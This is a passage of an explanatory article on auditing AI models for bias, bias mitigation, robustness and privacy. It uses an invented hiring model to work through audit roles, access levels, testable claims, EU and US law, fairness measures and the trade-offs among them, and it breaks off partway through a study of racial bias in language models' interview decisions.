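# Auditing an AI model for bias, bias mitigation, robustness and privacy: measures, verification and certification

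## What an auditor is asked to check, and the terms used

An algorithm audit examines an automated system to find out whether it meets requirements set in advance. The system might be a model that ranks job applicants, one that estimates whether a borrower will repay, or a general-purpose language model that an employer uses to sort CVs. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit more generally as a process of gathering relevant information about an object and judging it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements set for it. A note to the definition adds that the requirements have to come first, since otherwise nobody could tell which information was relevant.

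The dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why the order matters. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false alarm rates differed between Black and white defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) concludes from the dispute that without a clear specification of fairness, different analyses of the same data can conflict.

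An auditor also has to decide what to audit. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the European Data Protection Board's expert programme, separates the model from the system and the process around it. In hiring, the model is the trained algorithm that turns an application into a score. The system also includes the upload page, the data pipeline and the cut-off. The process also includes the recruiter who reads the score and decides whether to follow it. A model that performs well in the laboratory can still do harm when it is used in the process, so an auditor cannot assume that a finding about the model also holds for the process, or the reverse.

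### Who orders an audit and who carries it out

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias. A company's board may also request an audit to learn what its own engineers have built, and a bank may want a supplier's claims checked before it buys a credit model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds certification and the search for security weaknesses to these motives. Journalists and academics can begin audits on their own initiative.

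In an internal audit, the provider (the organisation that builds or supplies the model) examines its own work. Its staff can usually see everything and can repair faults before release. However, outsiders have little reason to trust the result, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders rarely see it.

An external audit is done by a party independent of the provider. ISO/IEC's vocabulary classes work by a consultant whom the provider controls as "first-party", like the provider's own, so hiring a consultant does not by itself make an audit external. The same vocabulary reserves "third-party" for someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. Cen and Alur instead call an independent auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires that auditor and "third-party" if it does not. The term "third-party audit"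 therefore does not by itself establish who paid for the audit.

Companies pay their own financial auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) borrows from that profession and allows the provider to pay its auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, include disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing.

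A certifying audit is an external audit in which the model passes or fails against published criteria, and a pass leads to a certificate. A risk or impact assessment, by contrast, can end in an open-ended list of concerns. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* allows the auditor either to test the model (direct assessment) or to judge the quality of evidence the provider submits from its own tests (indirect verification). Indirect verification saves effort where the provider already has a competent internal audit team, but gives weaker protection against rubber-stamping.

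Much of the work called auditing fits none of these descriptions well. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. It found that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role and that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. It concluded that such work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

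### The four properties

In an audit, bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people that the requirement rules out. These are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. The groups may differ in how often the model selects their members or in how often it makes errors about them. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) traces bias to both data and algorithms. A hiring model may have learned from a sample with few women in it, or from the decisions of past interviewers who graded similar candidates differently. Even with balanced data, a design choice can make a model favour some patterns over others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system may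 pass simple tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

Bias mitigation is whatever the provider does to reduce bias, and it can happen at any stage; ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) covers techniques for the whole life cycle of a system. Before training, the provider can rebalance or relabel the data. After training, it can adjust the model's outputs. During training, it can add a penalty to the quantity that the training procedure minimises. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did this to obtain test models with widely varying amounts of bias:

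training loss = ordinary loss + α × (average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0)²

A positive α pushes the two averages together, but a negative α rewards the gap between them, so the same technique can also create bias. To confirm that mitigation worked, an auditor needs the data or the model from both before and after the treatment.

Robustness is the ability of a model to keep performing when its inputs are altered, unfamiliar or faulty. Teixeira and colleagues distinguish four kinds. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs crafted to deceive the model, such as a CV with keywords in invisible type. Distributional robustness matters when the population changes, as when an employer starts recruiting abroad. Generalisation robustness means that the model has learned patterns that hold for new cases rather than just fitting the noise in its training data. Robustness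 to noise covers typing errors and missing fields. A model can be strong in one kind and weak in another, and the field has no standard metric for comparing models, so a requirement that a model be "robust" is too vague for an auditor to test.

The privacy of a trained model depends largely on what it reveals about the people in its training data. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes privacy as a system's ability to limit leaks of personal or critical data. People have extracted training data from models just by querying them. A subtler method is the membership inference attack, an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the training data came from people who had defaulted on a loan, revealing that someone's record was included would be damaging in itself. Privacy also has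 an administrative side, and Galdon Clavell's checklist covers the legal grounds for storing personal data and the time limits for erasing it. An auditor can check these in documents but needs to test the model for leaks.

The four properties interact. The OECD essay points out that a provider may have to give up some accuracy to reduce a measured bias, and that better privacy can change how an auditor assesses unequal impact. For example, if a provider deletes every applicant's sex from its records to protect their privacy, the auditor can't use those records to compare outcomes for men and women.

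### Verification, validation, certificates and proofs

Verification means checking whether a stated claim is true of the model. Validation means checking whether the claim, and the measure in it, capture the purpose of the requirement in the intended use. Suppose a provider claims that rewording a CV without changing its facts alters the hiring model's decision in fewer than 1 case in 100. To verify the claim, the auditor rewords several thousand CVs, runs both versions through the model and counts the changed decisions. The count may confirm the claim. But the claim would still fail validation if the employer was worried about applicants who write in a second language and every rewording was in fluent English.

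Validation therefore requires knowledge that verification does not. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US standards institute for a standard on AI testing, states that whoever validates a system has to know the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will use it. ISO/IEC's vocabulary instead emphasises time, tying the verification of claims to events or results that already exist and validation to an intended future use. The definitions are still not settled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft evaluation method published in August, again invited comments on how to define both terms. An audit report that uses either term should state what its author checked.

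A certificate is a document in which a body attests that a product, process or organisation meets stated criteria. For the hiring model, an independent body might review the test results for version 3 and certify that this version met the bias criteria. ISO/IEC uses "certification" only for attestation by a third party and calls the provider's own statement a "declaration". Neither document is by itself a legal guarantee, and the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it.

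A mathematical proof can establish how a model behaves without a test or a reviewer's judgement. Suppose a very simple model adds exactly 2 points to an applicant's score for each year of experience and selects anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant with 56 points stays selected if the recorded experience drops by up to 3 years, because 56 − 2 × 3 = 50, and also if it rises, because more experience only adds points. Researchers call the 3 years a certified radius, meaning the size of input change within which a proof guarantees that the model's answer stays the same. The term can be confusing because no certification body is involved. The guarantee covers only one applicant and one input, and it does not show whether experience should earn 2 points a year.

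Even narrow guarantees are hard to obtain for large models. In its outline, NIST describes formal (mathematical) verification as "not generally achievable" for them and expects evaluators to rely often on findings about tendencies and likelihoods. A certificate for a language model will therefore usually be based on samples and statistics.

### What the auditor can see

Auditors describe their access to a model with terms such as "black-box" and "white-box". The levels in the table follow Casper and colleagues, who add a category for material outside the model.

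| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs | Running test sets; searching by hand or by trial and error for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
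| White-box | The weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's output), the internal computations, and the ability to train the model further | Attacks that calculate which input change will do most damage; study of the model's internal mechanisms |
| Documents and data ("outside-the-box") | Training data, source code, design documents, details of deployment, results of the provider's own tests | Examining the data for bias; tracing a fault to a decision by the developers |

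Access to documents and data is separate from access to the model. An auditor with all of a hiring model's weights may not know whose applications it was trained on, and one with the complete training data may never have run the model. A spreadsheet of past decisions gives less than black-box access, because the auditor cannot choose the inputs and so cannot see what the model would have done with the same CV under a different name.

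Papers define these labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, counts training data as part of white-box access and the logs of a deployed system as part of grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places further training on the evaluator's own data at the grey-box level, while Casper and colleagues require white-box access for it. Goyal and colleagues use a series of levels rather than a single grey one, starting with the model's answer, then its raw score, then its internal layers one at a time. A reader therefore learns very little from the label "grey-box audit" on a report's cover, and would learn far more from a list of what the auditor received.

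An auditor's level of access tends to depend on who the auditor is. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have something between the two. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users typically have only black-box access, so the most independent auditors often have the least access. How much access is enough depends on what the auditor has to establish.

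### An invented hiring model

In an invented example, an employer uses a model that reads job applications and selects or rejects each applicant. The auditor has an audit set, meaning the cases on which an auditor measures a model. For each applicant in it, the auditor knows the applicant's sex, whether they are qualified for the job, and whether the model selected them.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
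| Applicants in the audit set | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 400 |
| Applicants the model selected | 450 | 380 |
| Selected applicants who were qualified | 400 | 320 |

An auditor with black-box access can find out whom the model selected by submitting each application and recording the output. Querying the model cannot establish which applicants are qualified, so the auditor needs another source for that label. The label is correct by assumption in the invented case, but in a real audit it comes from people, perhaps interviewers or former managers, whose judgements can carry the same bias as the labels in the training data.

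## Turning a requirement into a claim that can fail

If the employer's contract requires only that the hiring model be "fair to women", no result from the audit set could show a breach, because the employer and the provider could each choose a figure that suited them. Before any testing, someone has to rewrite the requirement as a claim, meaning a statement about the model that evidence can refute. A claim names a measure, a population, a tolerance and a level of confidence.

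### From a duty to a claim

The rewriting starts with the harm, because each harm needs its own measure. The employer may fear that the model rejects women who could do the job, or that it sends too few women to interview, whatever their qualifications. For the first harm, the natural measure is the share of qualified applicants that the model selects, calculated separately for women and men.

The claim then has to name the groups it compares, and each comparison needs its own claim. Women and men are the obvious pair here, but the employer may owe the same duty to older applicants or to people with disabilities. A model can also treat women well on average but treat women from one ethnic minority badly.

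The population is the set of people the claim is about, such as everyone who applied for this employer's office jobs in 2026. The audit set is normally a sample of that population. Two thousand applicants from one city can't settle a claim about the whole country, and a finding about 2026 holds for 2027 only if the applicants in both years are similar.

The tolerance is the largest departure from the ideal that the requirement allows. The ideal gap between women and men is zero, but few models will achieve that exactly, so the parties might agree on a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They have to agree before the test, since otherwise the provider can set the tolerance just above whatever gap the test finds.

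The confidence level sets how sure the auditor must be, given that a sample may be unrepresentative. At 95% confidence, a model whose true gap equals the tolerance would pass by chance in about 5 audits out of 100.

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the audit set, the model selected 400 of the 500 qualified men and 320 of the 400 qualified women, which is 80% of each, so the measured gap is zero. With samples of that size, the true rate for women could still be about 4.4 points lower than the rate for men, at 95% confidence. This is within the tolerance of 5 points, so the provider has shown that the model meets the requirement. If the tolerance were 3 points, the same data would not be enough to establish whether the model stayed within it. The model would then fail if the provider had to prove compliance, and pass if a critic had to prove a violation.

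The finished claim reads: among qualified people who applied for this employer's office jobs in 2026, version 3 of the model selects women at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below the rate for men, and the provider must show this with 95% confidence. The table gives one such claim for each of the four properties. The numbers are invented, and in every row the provider must show that the claim holds with 95% confidence.

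| Property | Harm | Groups | Measure and tolerance | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model rejects women who could do the job | Women compared with men | Share of qualified applicants selected: at most 5 points lower for women | People who applied for the employer's office jobs in 2026 |
| Bias mitigation | The model learns past interviewers' preference for men | Women compared with men | Share with the label "hire", among applicants whom a review panel rates as equally qualified: at most 2 points lower for women after relabelling, and at most a quarter of the earlier gap | Records in the training data for version 3 |
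| Robustness | The wording of a CV decides the outcome | People writing in their first language and in a second language, each tested separately | Share of decisions that change when someone rewords the CV without changing its facts: below 1% in each group | CVs the employer received in 2026 |
| Privacy | An outsider, perhaps a current boss, learns that someone once applied for another job | People whose applications are in the training data | Share of them whom a named membership inference attack identifies, when set to flag 1% of outsiders wrongly: at most 2% | Everyone in the training data, with a comparable set of outsiders |

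The mitigation claim includes the gap before mitigation because a provider could otherwise take credit for a gap that had always been small. Testing second-language writers separately in the robustness claim fixes the earlier claim about reworded CVs. An attacker who flagged 1% of people at random would identify 1% of those in the training data, so the privacy claim's tolerance of 2% lets the attack do twice as well as chance. The privacy claim covers only the named attack, so a stronger one might expose more people without refuting it.

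### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It classifies most models that screen job applicants or assess borrowers as "high-risk" and places duties on their providers. Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable, and "sufficiently representative" leaves room for argument about whether a data set with 5% women qualifies.

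Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, so an auditor already has one claim to verify. The article requires no similar declaration for robustness and sets no number for an "appropriate" level. For privacy, the article's cybersecurity duties cover "confidentiality attacks", a phrase broad enough to include membership inference. EU data protection law also applies to the personal data involved.

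These duties do not bind providers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

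A model already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If the provider sells version 3 of the hiring model in November 2027 and does not change its design, it can keep selling version 3 without meeting Articles 10 and 15. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

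The Omnibus also moved a permission from Article 10 to the new Article 4a and widened it. A provider may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission now also covers organisations that deploy AI systems and providers of systems that are not high-risk, and it already applies, so that providers can prepare. A provider may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Other parties may not access the data. Read literally, this could prevent an external auditor from seeing the records, and the auditor might then have to rely on the provider's calculations.

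A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. It doesn't automatically count as meeting the article's accuracy or robustness requirements.

### The draft European standards

The Act leaves much of the missing detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The relevant document for bias is a draft standard, prEN 18283. DIN, the German standards body, dates the English draft to November 2026 in its listing *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that public comment opened in October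 and describes what the draft requires.

By her account, the provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Because language is on the list, the provider of the hiring model would have to consider applicants who write in a second language. The provider then chooses a metric for each risk, justifies the choice and sets the error tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile", which is part of the system's technical documentation.

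The draft's tests also require evidence that a system is acceptable instead of presuming that it is. A provider that had set a tolerance of 3 points would therefore fail on the invented data above for lack of evidence, even though the measured gap was zero. The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so a provider could meet the standard without finding out whether recruiters follow the model's advice more readily for men.

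The draft makes the provider write down the groups, the measure and the tolerance, but lets the provider choose the measure and the size of the tolerance. Other European documents do much the same. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias, sets out several fairness measures side by side, including equality of opportunity and demographic parity. The draft standard on risk management, according to the summary in ELOT's *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

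The Official Journal cited the first standard in support of the Act, on quality management, on 14 October 2026. So at that date no provider could claim a presumption of compliance from a standard on bias, datasets, robustness or cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is a published draft, and its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 July 2026. *Standardised bias?*, an article on Europe's standards bodies, lists a standard on dataset quality and governance as still in drafting. It also notes that the technical specification on treating unwanted bias, which Europe adopted from ISO/IEC, is not a standard. Providers can use it as guidance, but following it creates no presumption of compliance.

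Until the Commission cites the missing standards, an auditor who tests a hiring model for robustness has to derive a testable claim from the word "appropriate" and the facts of the case. The written reasons for the tolerance then matter as much as the test result, because a court or regulator would have nothing else to check the tolerance against.

### The four-fifths rule in the United States

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. The rule uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The invented model selects 38% of women and 45% of men, so its ratio is about 0.84 and it passes. It would fail if it selected fewer than 360 of the 1,000 women.

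The rule is a screening test that leaves room for judgement. Agencies may find adverse impact even when the ratio is above the threshold if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and they may disregard a larger difference based on only a few applicants. An employer whose ratio falls below the threshold can defend the procedure with a validation study, which in these guidelines means evidence that the procedure relates to job performance. The rule specifies a measure, a tolerance and the groups to compare, defined by race, sex and ethnicity, but it does not account for which applicants are qualified.

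In court, the burden of proof shifts between the complainant and the employer, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law. Title VII is the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and disparate-impact liability is liability for a practice that falls more heavily on one group, even without proof of intent. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An American complainant must therefore produce evidence before the employer has to justify the practice, whereas the European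 draft calls for evidence from the provider from the start.

Federal enforcement of this kind of claim has largely stopped. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, removed its guidance on AI in employment from its website in January 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). On 15 September 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close every investigation into alleged disparate impact by the end of the month. It has also cut many of its in-house statisticians and labour economists, whom it would need to build a case about a hiring model, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Credit models face less federal scrutiny too, because the Federal Trade Commission has renounced disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact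 For Discrimination Cases*.

The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026 and concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for statistical disparities pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The opinion accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

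In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. She argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Intent is hard to prove in such cases. In her view, disparate-impact law rightly tests any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

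This dispute affects how providers mitigate bias as well as how auditors measure it. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a change that is neutral on its face counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, a provider that retrains a model to raise its impact ratio for a racial group could create legal trouble for the employer. Removing a question because it predicts nothing about the job would be legally safer, even if the ratio improved as a result.

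The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. The official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared. It also quoted the EEOC's statement that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. One of those agencies, the Office of Personnel Management, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

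Title VII remains in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and when the EEOC closed its investigations, it sent the complainants letters that allow them to sue on their own. New York City's audit law also uses impact ratios but doesn't set a pass mark. An auditor can still adopt 0.8 as a tolerance, but the report should justify the choice and not present 0.8 as a threshold that federal agencies currently enforce.

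### Who should choose the measure and the tolerance

The best argument for leaving the choice to providers is that a single rule gives poor results in some settings. Napolitano, who is critical of the European arrangements, gives an example. A tool screens CVs from two groups of 100 candidates, with 50 qualified candidates in one group and 20 in the other. If it recommends 80% of the qualified candidates in each group and nobody else, it recommends 40 people from the first group and 16 from the second. The impact ratio is then 0.4, half the minimum under the four-fifths rule. To recommend 30 from each group instead, the tool would have to include at least 10 unqualified people from the second group. As she explains, a tool cannot in general satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when the groups differ in this way, and the draft standard acknowledges the conflict.

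The right choice also depends on which errors do the most harm. In hiring, an employer may care most about overlooking qualified people, while in fraud detection the worst error may be falsely accusing someone who depends on a benefit. If lawmakers set one measure and one threshold for hiring, credit, education and welfare, the rule would probably be wrong for some of them, and a technical committee has no obvious authority to decide how much inequality a society should accept. *Standardised bias?* lists legitimacy among the limits of standardisation, along with feasibility and fundamental rights.

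But the provider also benefits if the model passes. In the invented model, the gap is zero among qualified applicants and 7 points in overall selection rates. A provider that knew both figures could choose the measure with no gap, set a tolerance of 5 points and describe the choice as suited to the context. With that tolerance, the model would fail on overall selection rates. Fixing the tolerance before the official test doesn't prevent this if the provider has already run the test in private.

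Meta defended its job advertising by a standard of its own, relevance to the user, under which a gender skew could count as good performance. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook's algorithm showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Meta argued that the algorithm aimed to reach the people most interested in each advertisement. France's equality regulator nevertheless found the practice discriminatory in October 2025, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had done that February.

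The scope of prEN 18283 leaves some room for this kind of reasoning. DIN's summary includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The summary adds "in the context of the AI Act", so a provider can't simply declare unlawful discrimination to be wanted, but its specification still helps determine what counts as bias. Napolitano's sharpest objection is that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, and a rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it considered acceptable. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance.

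The argument that the choice of measure should depend on context is persuasive, because no single measure suits every use. It is a much weaker reason to let the provider choose alone, since employers, regulators and the people affected also know the context, and it is no reason to keep the choice confidential. An auditor who has to use the provider's measure can still report the model's results on measures the provider did not choose, and can ask whether the provider's written justification would have supported one of those equally well.

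## Measuring bias in a model's decisions

The common measures of bias in yes-or-no decisions all start from four counts for each group, which statisticians arrange in a table called a confusion matrix. For the invented hiring model, the counts are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 320 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 80 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 60 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 450 | 540 |

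### Measures that compare groups

Each measure below requires some quantity to be equal for men and women.

| Measure | Quantity that should be equal | Men | Women | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: selected ÷ all applicants | 0.45 | 0.38 | One group gets fewer interviews, whatever the reason |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 0.80 | 0.80 | Qualified people in one group are turned away more often |
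| Equalised odds | True positive rate, and also the false positive rate: unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.10 | Errors of either kind fall more heavily on one group |
| Predictive parity | Precision: qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 0.89 | 0.84 | Selection is a less reliable sign of ability in one group |
| Calibration within groups | Qualified with score s ÷ all with score s, for every s | No scores | No scores | The same score means different things in different groups |

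An auditor can express a departure from demographic parity as a difference or as a ratio:

demographic parity gap = 0.45 − 0.38 = 0.07

impact ratio = 0.38 ÷ 0.45 = 0.84

The ratio and the gap can give different impressions. If the model selected only 4.5% of men and 3.8% of women, the ratio would still be 0.84, but the gap would be 0.7 points. For more than two groups, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) takes the largest difference between any two groups and tracks which group the model favours.

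Equal opportunity and equalised odds require true labels of who is qualified. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing black-box models, calls this "a strong assumption". Demographic parity doesn't require these labels, but it ignores qualifications, so even a model that selected exactly the qualified applicants would have a demographic parity gap of 10 points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A model that makes no errors satisfies both. Equal opportunity is the weaker requirement, and *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) describes it as adequate where wrongful rejection is the main worry, as it often is in hiring. False positives matter more where selection can do harm, for example when a bank grants a loan that the borrower cannot repay. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI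 aided decision making* (2021) lists a separate measure, predictive equality, which compares only false positive rates.

Predictive parity and calibration concern what a recruiter can infer from the model's output. If recruiters notice that 89% of the men the model selects are qualified but only 84% of the women, they have reason to discount its recommendations of women. Calibration applies the same idea to scores. Of the applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% of the men and 70% of the women should be qualified. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition, in which the two shares must be equal but need not match the score.

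The invented model only selects or rejects applicants, so its counts allow just a rough check of calibration. Among rejected applicants, 100 of 550 men (18%) and 80 of 620 women (13%) were qualified, so the chance that a rejected applicant was qualified also differs by sex.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In the audit set, 50% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified. These shares are the base rates, and Chouldechova showed how they tie the other quantities together. Let p be a group's base rate. As shares of the whole group, true positives are p × TPR and false positives are (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing false positives by true positives gives (1 − precision) ÷ precision, and rearranging gives:

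FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.10 for men and 0.667 × 0.1875 × 0.80 = 0.10 for women. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a model that never selects an unqualified person.

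To raise the precision for women to the men's level while still selecting 320 qualified women, the provider would have to cut the number of unqualified women selected from 60 to 40. The false positive rate for women would fall to 0.067, so equalised odds would no longer hold. The model would also select only 360 women, which would lower the impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.80.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When both error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is therefore:

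gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates = 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

This accounts for the whole gap in the invented model. The provider could close the gap while keeping equalised odds only by making TPR equal FPR, which would mean selecting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. An auditor can also use the formula to check whether base rates explain a gap. If the gap were 12 points, with the same base rates and the same error rates for men, the error rates for women would have to differ from those for men, and base rates could not explain the whole gap.

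Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that produce scores. Unless the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, its scores cannot meet all three of these conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for qualified people, and equal average scores across groups for unqualified people.

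To see why, let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people, each the same for men and women. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If the two groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if a model nearly meets all three conditions, the groups' base rates must be nearly equal or the model's predictions must be nearly perfect.

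These results explain the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at the higher cut-offs, so with these different reoffending rates, some imbalance in its error rates was inevitable. ProPublica and the developer had each reported a real property of the tool. The results do not determine which property should matter more when a high score can lead to a harsher penalty.

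### When the "qualified" label is biased

Every measure in the table except demographic parity relies on someone's judgement of who is qualified. Suppose prejudiced interviewers had wrongly marked 100 qualified women as unqualified, so that 500 women were actually qualified, not 400. A model trained on similar judgements might treat those 100 like the other women labelled unqualified and select 10 of them. The true positive rate for women would then be (320 + 10) ÷ 500 = 0.66, compared with 0.80 for men. The audit would still give 0.80 for both, because the model and the audit set would share the error.

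An auditor who relied on the labels would also have wrongly attributed the 7-point gap in selection rates to a difference in qualifications. The real base rate would be 50% for both groups, and the entire gap would come from rejecting qualified women.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues studied this kind of error on seven datasets. They changed positive labels to negative for members of a disadvantaged group in the training data, but left the test data unchanged so that they could measure the effect. Biased labels harmed fairness more than having few members of the group in the training data did. They also note that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases American crime data against Black people. The base rates in the COMPAS data may therefore partly reflect policing.

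An auditor rarely has a clean set of labels like the one in this experiment. A separate panel can reveal some of the error by judging a sample of applications, provided that it doesn't share the interviewers' prejudice. Later job performance is another possible check, but only for people who got the job. Selection rates don't depend on the labels, so they are worth reporting even when the claim under audit concerns only qualified applicants.

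### Paired applications

Group measures compare people who may differ in many ways besides sex. A counterfactual test instead gives the model two versions of one application that differ only in a detail such as a name or a pronoun. It is a strict test of individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. Economists have long tested employers in the same way, by sending out fictitious applications and counting the replies.

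Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real American job postings, they created four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Only the pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443:

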